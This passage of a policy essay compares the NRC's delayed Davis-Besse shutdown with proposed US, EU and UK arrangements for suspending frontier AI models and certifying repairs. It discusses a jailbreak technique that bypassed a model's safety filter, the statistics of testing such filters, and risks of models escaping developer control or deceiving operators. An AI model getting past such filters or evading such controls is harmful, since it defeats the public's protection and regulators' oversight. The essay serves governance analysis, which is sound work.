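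### A reactor shutdown order that stayed in draft

In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nearly ordered FirstEnergy to shut down Davis-Besse, its reactor in Ohio. The commission's inspector general reconstructed the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002).

A thick steel cap covers the vessel that holds the reactor's fuel. Dozens of tubes called nozzles pass through the cap and guide the rods that control the reaction. Early in 2001, engineers at another plant found cracks running around two nozzles. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside the vessel could force the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. Plants had to shut down their reactors to inspect the nozzles. In August the NRC asked the twelve most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

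By November ten plants had inspected or agreed to inspect, and the NRC had given an eleventh until 19 January. FirstEnergy wanted to delay inspecting Davis-Besse until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. Cracks had been found in all six other reactors of the same make. On 16 November the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft shutdown order. In his covering note, he called it "unacceptable" for a plant to run past the deadline without an inspection. The agency's lawyers raised no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

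About six days later, a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. That afternoon the company sent a list of measures, which included shutting down on 16 February, running the reactor about seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assigning an operator to respond to an accident.

On 28 November about a dozen or more NRC staff discussed the offer and voted twice. The first vote was on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people favoured the order. For the second vote, the manager in charge asked only whether anyone expected a nozzle to blow out, or another serious event to occur, before 16 February, and nobody did. The head of the reactor office asked the three dissenters whether they wanted to file a formal objection. They declined, and he then accepted the offer.

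The two questions differ because a person can think an accident unlikely in the next eleven weeks and still think the plant should close, since even a small chance of a meltdown may be too great a risk. The NRC's legal standard was whether it had "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is closer to the first question. Staff told the commissioners' assistants that four of the agency's five safety principles were not explicitly met.

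### The owner's costs

The inspector general found that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had told officials how much it would cost to add a shutdown a few months before a planned one. Staff acknowledged taking this into account, and one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners. Costs had also influenced the original deadline, which staff chose partly to give plants time to schedule the work. When the commissioners' assistants asked why 5 January was more dangerous than 31 December, the staff had no good answer.

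Some of the reasons for waiting were practical. One engineer thought only two sets of the inspection equipment needed existed in the country, so a closed reactor might have sat idle for weeks. FirstEnergy also warned that a separate shutdown would expose inspectors to more radiation. Officials also worried about a legal fight, but a telephone call would have been enough to close the plant. FirstEnergy's president said he had told the head of the reactor office that the plant would close before the deadline if NRC staff remained unconvinced.

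The inspector general also criticised the standard of proof that staff applied. Many were unwilling to act without conclusive evidence of a leak, which the law did not require and which they could get only by shutting down the reactor and inspecting it.

The commissioners unanimously rejected most of the findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), their chairman, Richard Meserve, called all but one of them "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He said staff considered costs only after concluding that the plant was safe enough, and that the August request had always allowed a later date if there was a good justification. He conceded that the staff, who took a year to document their reasons, should have done so sooner.

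Congress's auditors, the GAO, sided more with the inspector general. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concluded that the NRC's process for allowing the delay "lacks credibility". The agency had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it borrowed guidance for changing a licence and did not always follow it. GAO found that the agency's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. This finding weakens Meserve's defence, because costs were supposed to count only once staff had established safety. The NRC disagreed with GAO's recommendation to write guidance for shutdown decisions.

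### The hole in the vessel head

Davis-Besse closed on 16 February 2002 as agreed. Inspectors found cracks in five nozzles, and in March workers unexpectedly discovered that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the reactor's steel cap. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

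Meserve objected that it was unfair to judge the delay by damage the staff did not know about. His objection was reasonable, since the acid had probably been causing corrosion for several years and a December inspection would have found it only six or seven weeks sooner. But he also relied on hindsight when he said the inspection had proved the staff right about the cracks. By his own reasoning, the moderate size of the cracks can't show that the decision was good, because the staff learned it only afterwards.

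The more serious failure came earlier. GAO found that NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaking acid without recognising their importance. Because the agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, as one would expect from a familiarity threat. FirstEnergy employees also knowingly gave the NRC false information about earlier inspections, which the company admitted in 2006 when it agreed to pay $28 million.

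The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years, until March 2004, although it had earlier found it hard to close the reactor for six weeks. FirstEnergy replaced the damaged cap and repaired other safety equipment, and the NRC required it to bring in outside assessors every year for five years after the restart. Embarrassment may have made officials stricter, but the repairs alone would have taken a long time. The burden of proof had also shifted to FirstEnergy. In 2001 the reactor could run unless the NRC acted, so any doubt favoured the company, but after the discovery it had to stay shut until the NRC was satisfied. GAO did not examine the restart decision, so the 2001 delay is far better documented than the certification that followed.

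### Why well-known failures mislead

The KBA's approval and the delay at Davis-Besse are well documented because something went wrong. Courts, auditors and inspectors general rarely write long reports about a repair that worked, so a collection of their reports makes failure look common.

Suppose regulators approve 1,000 repairs and 20 of them are bad. If half of the bad repairs lead to a published investigation, but only one in 500 of the good ones does, there will be ten published investigations of bad repairs and about two of good ones. Failures would then make up about 83% of the published cases, although only 2% of the repairs failed.

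The NRC gave extra time to two of the twelve vulnerable plants covered by its deadline. D.C. Cook's second reactor in Michigan, which waited until 19 January, gets only a few lines in the inspector general's report, while Davis-Besse became a national scandal. Davis-Besse alone would suggest that extending a deadline leads to disaster.

Counting every repair without a scandal as a success would be wrong too. If the Court of Justice had denied Deutsche Umwelthilfe the right to sue, the Volkswagen update would probably still be considered a sound repair. Retesting a random sample of remedies would give a better estimate. American manufacturers issue around a thousand recalls a year, which would provide enough remedies to sample.

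## Ways to divide the roles for AI models

Governments suspend AI models too rarely for anyone to study a sample of the results, as a regulator could with car recalls. Anyone dividing the roles has to choose among designs with little or no track record. The present American arrangement combines President Trump's order of 2 June, Executive Order 14409, with the Commerce Department's export controls. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June and introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which leaked in October. The European Union's AI Act is already law.

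In the table, a "verifier" is a private organisation that assesses a developer's safety practices.

| | Present US arrangement | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Government testers, if the developer agrees | Developer and licensed verifier | Developer, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Developer and registered verifier | Developer; the AI Office can also test |
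| Setting the standard | NSA director decides which models to review; no public pass mark | Federal government | Congress, with rules by a new Commerce official | Congress | The Act and a code of practice |
| Ordering the restriction | Commerce Secretary by order, White House by request | Court, at an attorney general's request | Commerce Secretary | Court, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
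| Judging the remedy | CAISI and the NSA, in June | Presumably the court | Commerce Secretary | Presumably the court | AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Lifting the restriction | Commerce Secretary | Presumably the court | Commerce Secretary, by written criteria | Presumably the court | European Commission |
| Monitoring afterwards | Commerce, relying on the developer's promises | Verifier, reporting to CAISI | Verifier, reporting to Commerce | Verifier, reporting imminent risks to Commerce | AI Office |
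| Who pays for tests | Government, with developers' help | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer for its own, the EU for the Commission's |
| Who may appeal | Developer, mainly on constitutional grounds | Parties to the court case | Developer, usually only after a final order | Parties to the court case | Developer, in the EU courts |
| What officials must publish | Nothing | Court rulings, unless sealed | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift | Court rulings, unless sealed | No general duty to publish evaluations |

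### The arrangement under Executive Order 14409

Under section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of its standards institute.

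The benchmark determines which models officials will examine, but not which ones pass, because a model crosses the threshold based on its capability, regardless of its safeguards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a workable mandatory system would need such a benchmark. It would also need a way to tell developers which fixes are sufficient. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for release.

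The order contains no procedure for suspending a model or approving a repair, and developers cannot sue to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also leaves unclear who should do the technical work and with what resources. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had access to it.

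The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors, and proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court. They would be better protected against pressure from a developer than from the government whose order they were reviewing.

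### Moving or strengthening CAISI

Most proposals in Congress start from the existing testing centre, CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, so that a later administration could not simply abolish it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). It would authorise $20 million a year, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte, its sponsor, called the funding insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

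More money and a legal basis would make CAISI a stronger tester, but it would still report to the secretary who signs export orders. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of the standards institute but keeping it within Commerce. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. Moving it to another department would put the tester and the export-control office under different secretaries, but both would still answer to the president, who reportedly directed the June order. Giving CAISI's director a fixed term and protection from dismissal would limit the president's control, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to grant officials such protection.

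Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for a broader law on 7 October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the standards institute would set safety standards, government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The principles contain no legislative text, and her staff had not settled how to enforce them, so it is unclear who would suspend or readmit a model.

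One of Cantwell's aides suggested that national security experts test whether AI models help with weapons, while outside groups test whether AI agents deceive their operators. People who understand each test would run it, but there would be no second opinion on either danger because each group would examine a different one.

The Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI more power. CAISI's director would have licensed and overseen the private verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Cybersecurity Dive reports that verifiers would have sent their audits to the centre. This would have created a new self-review threat, because a verifier's mistake would also have embarrassed the office that licensed it. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that CAISI should stay out of licensing and enforcement and develop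 measurement methods for other officials to use. I think this is the better use of the centre, because it could report an awkward result without contradicting one of its own decisions.

Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft. Many Democrats opposed it because it would have overridden too many state laws, and the sponsors turned parts of it into separate bills.

### Licensed private verifiers

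The most developed of those bills is the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and it was still pending in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would require a developer to hire a licensed verifier if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would see the developer's unredacted records and report at least every six months. After each report, the process would work as follows:

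1. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems.
2. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
3. The developer sends that opinion to Commerce, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

The verifier sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a gentler version before officials see the original. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

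The standard for safeguards is less precise than the timetable. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether safeguards meet that standard. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the argument for licensing verifiers instead of only funding CAISI is that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Supporters hope competing verifiers will invent them.

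But competition can also reward leniency, because the developer chooses and pays its verifier. King expects verifiers to build reputations for good work, and adds that developers will avoid any that are slow or expensive. A thorough verifier may well be slow and expensive. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were also chosen and paid by the factories they audited, and they missed most violations.

Licensing lets the government respond. The bill requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, counts revocation among the bill's strengths. Whether revocation deters leniency depends on how often Commerce discovers bad work. Suppose leniency earns a verifier an extra $5 million a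 year in fees, and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 10% a year. Catastrophes are rare, so if Commerce acted only after one, the chance would be far below 10%.

Commerce could raise the chance by ordering extra assessments that repeat a verifier's work, which the bill allows. The GAO would also report each year on how independent the verifiers were. The bill does not assign verifiers at random or pay them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat study, but Congress could add both without creating another agency.

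### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The verifiers have no power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk and would decide when to readmit it. He would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom he would have to consult but could overrule. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions, without authorising any money or special hiring powers.

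The earlier draft divided the roles further. According to the Washington Examiner piece, if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a federal or state attorney general could ask a court to block it. The FRONTIER Act moved the decision back into one department, presumably because a secretary can act faster than a court.

In exchange, the bill limits how the secretary uses the power. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would be enough. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer applies for release, the secretary must answer in writing within 14 days.

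The developer can also ask for a hearing, where the department has to show adequate evidence for its order. But the secretary may choose the hearing officer. A court also can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. A department could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a judge examined its reasons.

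### Persuading a court first

Anthropic's leaked draft would bring in a judge much earlier. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce would have to petition a federal court before it could block a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model.

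Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the verifiers. This separates the roles more clearly than any other American proposal. The judge would have no earlier order to defend and would hear from two sides with opposite interests, which is close to the arrangement Dewatripont and Tirole favour for gathering evidence. A court that issues an order can normally change or end it, so the judge would probably also decide whether a repair was adequate.

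Hashim mainly objects that the draft would make dangerous models too hard to stop. It would require the judge to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes, not the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic had just lost two products to an order it considered unjustified, and its draft would mainly prevent orders of that kind.

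The draft is also weaker on verifiers, who could certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay verifiers as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Even so, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects verifiers to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws and has suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

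### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission more of the six steps than any American proposal gives to one body. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. It can request access to the model, including its source code.

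Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring one.

The AI Office may first open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the developer's commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This declaration works as a certificate, and the Commission would have a reason to defend it if those measures later failed. A binding decision should at least make clear what the developer has to do, which the promises that ended the Fable 5 controls did not.

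Developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have done so when Fable 5 went on sale in June.

Outside experts partly offset the combination of roles. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. They might notice a danger that the Commission's own staff missed, but the Commission selects them and need not follow their advice. The panel's formal alerts also warn only about dangerous models, not about restrictions that have lasted too long.

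A developer normally has the right to comment before the Commission imposes a measure, and can ask the EU courts to annul it afterwards. This should discourage unjustified decisions. But on complex technical questions, EU judges usually look only for clear errors. A case also often takes more than a year, and the measure stays in force during that time unless the court suspends it.

As in the United States, courts are even less likely to correct a lenient decision, because outsiders can usually challenge an EU decision only if it concerns them directly and individually. The environmental group that got Germany's approval of the Volkswagen update overturned sued in a national court, which had different rules on who may sue.

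### A British second opinion

The UK's AISI tests models but cannot restrict or readmit them, so it has no such decisions of its own to defend. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and has more influence within its government than CAISI has in its own. AISI could test a repair to an American model alongside CAISI, as foreign regulators did for the 737 MAX. Unlike those regulators, who could keep the aircraft out of their own airspace, AISI could only give an opinion.

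Getting access would be difficult. AISI needs the developer's consent, which Anthropic refused for one model in September. Conner also lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The June order required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5, so British testers would have needed Commerce's permission to check the repair that Commerce had demanded. An order could avoid this by exempting AISI in advance.

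AISI is also less independent of CAISI than you might expect of an institute in another country. The two have agreed to share research and testing, and they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. If they use the same attacks, they will miss the same weaknesses. The British government also wants good relations with Washington and access to American models, so AISI might hesitate to contradict CAISI's findings in public. I would still use AISI as a second tester for important repairs, as long as it chose its own attacks and recorded its verdict before seeing CAISI's.

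### Safeguards that need no new agency

Commerce could adopt several safeguards by changing its own procedures. The most useful is to state the criteria for lifting a restriction in the order that imposes it, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Officials then could not quietly raise or lower the standard after seeing the repair.

A criterion for Fable 5 might have required the filter to let through no more than 1% of attempts with Amazon's technique. If the filter blocks all of 299 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. But a filter that lets through only 0.5% has a 78% chance of failing this test. If the test instead uses 3,000 attempts and allows up to 20 failures, a filter that lets through 1% is about as likely to fail as before, while one that lets through 0.5% passes about 92% of the time. Automated attacks make the larger test practical,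 so testers can protect the public without rejecting many good repairs.

The figures are reliable only if the attempts resemble those of real attackers, who will change their methods. Officials may also discover a second weakness after issuing the order. They should then be able to add a criterion, but only if they give a dated, written reason.

A second safeguard is to choose testers who did not advise on the restriction. In a centre as small as CAISI, that might mean reserving two or three people before anyone discusses an order. This reduces the motive to defend earlier advice more than it reduces pressure from superiors, since the testers would still work for the same secretary.

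The testers should then publish a summary under their own names. In a single page, they could state how many attacks they tried, how long they had, which version they tested, whether it met the criteria and what reservations they had. None of this would help an attacker much. In June, such a summary would have replaced the one sentence in which Anthropic relayed CAISI's view. The secretary should not be allowed to edit the summary, since he may have reasons to want a different result.

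A time limit discourages unnecessary delay because an order restricting a model expires unless an official signs a new finding. However, a developer might stall until the deadline, or a busy department might let a sound order lapse. Renewal addresses the second problem, but it doesn't stop an official from renewing every order by habit.

Finally, an outside auditor such as the GAO could review each case a year later. It should examine informal requests and refused repairs as well as releases, because an audit of releases alone would push officials towards refusing. The FRONTIER Act requires reports to Congress twice a year, but the secretary would write them himself. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to consider a power to override restrictions. Such a power would rarely help, because Congress would normally need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both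 houses.

### Objections to dividing the roles

The shortage of testers remains the strongest argument against a second agency, and the shortage has worsened since June. CAISI has lost its director and, according to the LessWrong post, its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. The shortage is a much weaker argument against written criteria, published summaries and time limits, which require hardly any extra testers.

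Some evidence will be classified, such as intelligence that a foreign government is using a model. Judges and GAO auditors can examine secret material in private, and the federally funded research centres have staff with security clearances. A developer usually can't see this material, so if a hearing depends on the developer to expose weak evidence, that evidence may go unchallenged. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to give the developer everything he relied on, with no stated exception for classified material. The secretary might therefore leave his best evidence out of the order.

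Delay is more dangerous when suspending an AI model than when reinstating it. If a model is helping people attack hospitals, waiting for a second body to approve a suspension could be disastrous. Once the model is offline, it can't be used in new attacks, though a few more days of review delay users and cost the developer money. This favours letting one official suspend a model quickly and bringing in a second reviewer before the suspension is lifted. The second reviewer would also need a deadline, or the official's department could blame the reviewer for a ban that never ends.

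Divided roles also make it easier to avoid blame. If a repair fails, the tester can say the secretary chose to release the model, and the secretary can say the tester approved it. The Grenfell inquiry recommended a single regulator because it was concerned about scattered responsibility. But combining the roles does not guarantee that it will be clear who is responsible. When members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler about the June assessment, he pointed to another office in his own department. Requiring a named official to sign each step would help under either arrangement.

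### Fable 5 under two designs

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have changed different decisions in June.

| What happened | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June: Lutnick's order takes both models offline | Lutnick can order this, but must identify an imminent catastrophic risk and state the lifting criteria | Commerce petitions a judge, and the models probably stay online meanwhile |
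| Later in June: officials reject Anthropic's first changes | Anthropic can apply for release and get a written answer within 14 days | If the judge has blocked the models, both sides present tests of the changes |
| 26 June: Mythos 5 returns for approved users | Lutnick lifts part of the order and publishes his reasons | The judge could allow a limited release |
| 30 June: the controls end after Anthropic makes promises | Lutnick must lift the order once Anthropic meets the criteria | There is nothing to lift if Commerce lost or never filed |

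Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could still have acted within a day of Amazon's warning, but he would have had to identify a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If he had relied on the danger of cyber weapons, the model would have had to provide help that the public could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same flaws would then have been a legal defence. Lutnick could also have suspended only some uses of the model, such as requests about hacking.

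The bill might not have changed the release date. If Anthropic had applied on 15 June, when its engineers met CAISI's director, Lutnick's answer would have been due on 29 June, one day before the controls ended. A provisional order could have lasted until 27 July. But if Lutnick had refused, he would have had to explain to Anthropic what was wrong with the first changes, although the bill would not have required him to publish the explanation. Once Anthropic had met the stated criteria, he also could not have kept refusing until it promised to cooperate on future models, unless he had made that promise one of the criteria.

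Under the bill, Lutnick would still have judged the repair, and he might have avoided the bill altogether. The bill would be the only lawful way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. His lawyers could have argued that an export order rested on that different reason, so the bill didn't apply.

Under Anthropic's draft, I think Commerce would probably have lost, or decided not to file. Amazon's report included one working demonstration of an attack, and an outside expert who read it thought the government had overreacted. Commerce would have struggled to persuade a judge that more than 50 people were in imminent danger. Fable 5 would have stayed on sale, and the government would have had no repair to certify, though Anthropic might have built the filter anyway. If officials were right that the technique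 unlocked the model's full hacking ability, the public would have been exposed to that ability while the judge considered the case.

It is unclear whether either design would have changed what happened to GPT-5.6. Anthropic's draft bars agencies from suspending a model, but OpenAI agreed to a government request. The FRONTIER Act covers any government action that has the effect of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which might include such a request. OpenAI would have had to sue the administration to settle that question, while still waiting for its approval.
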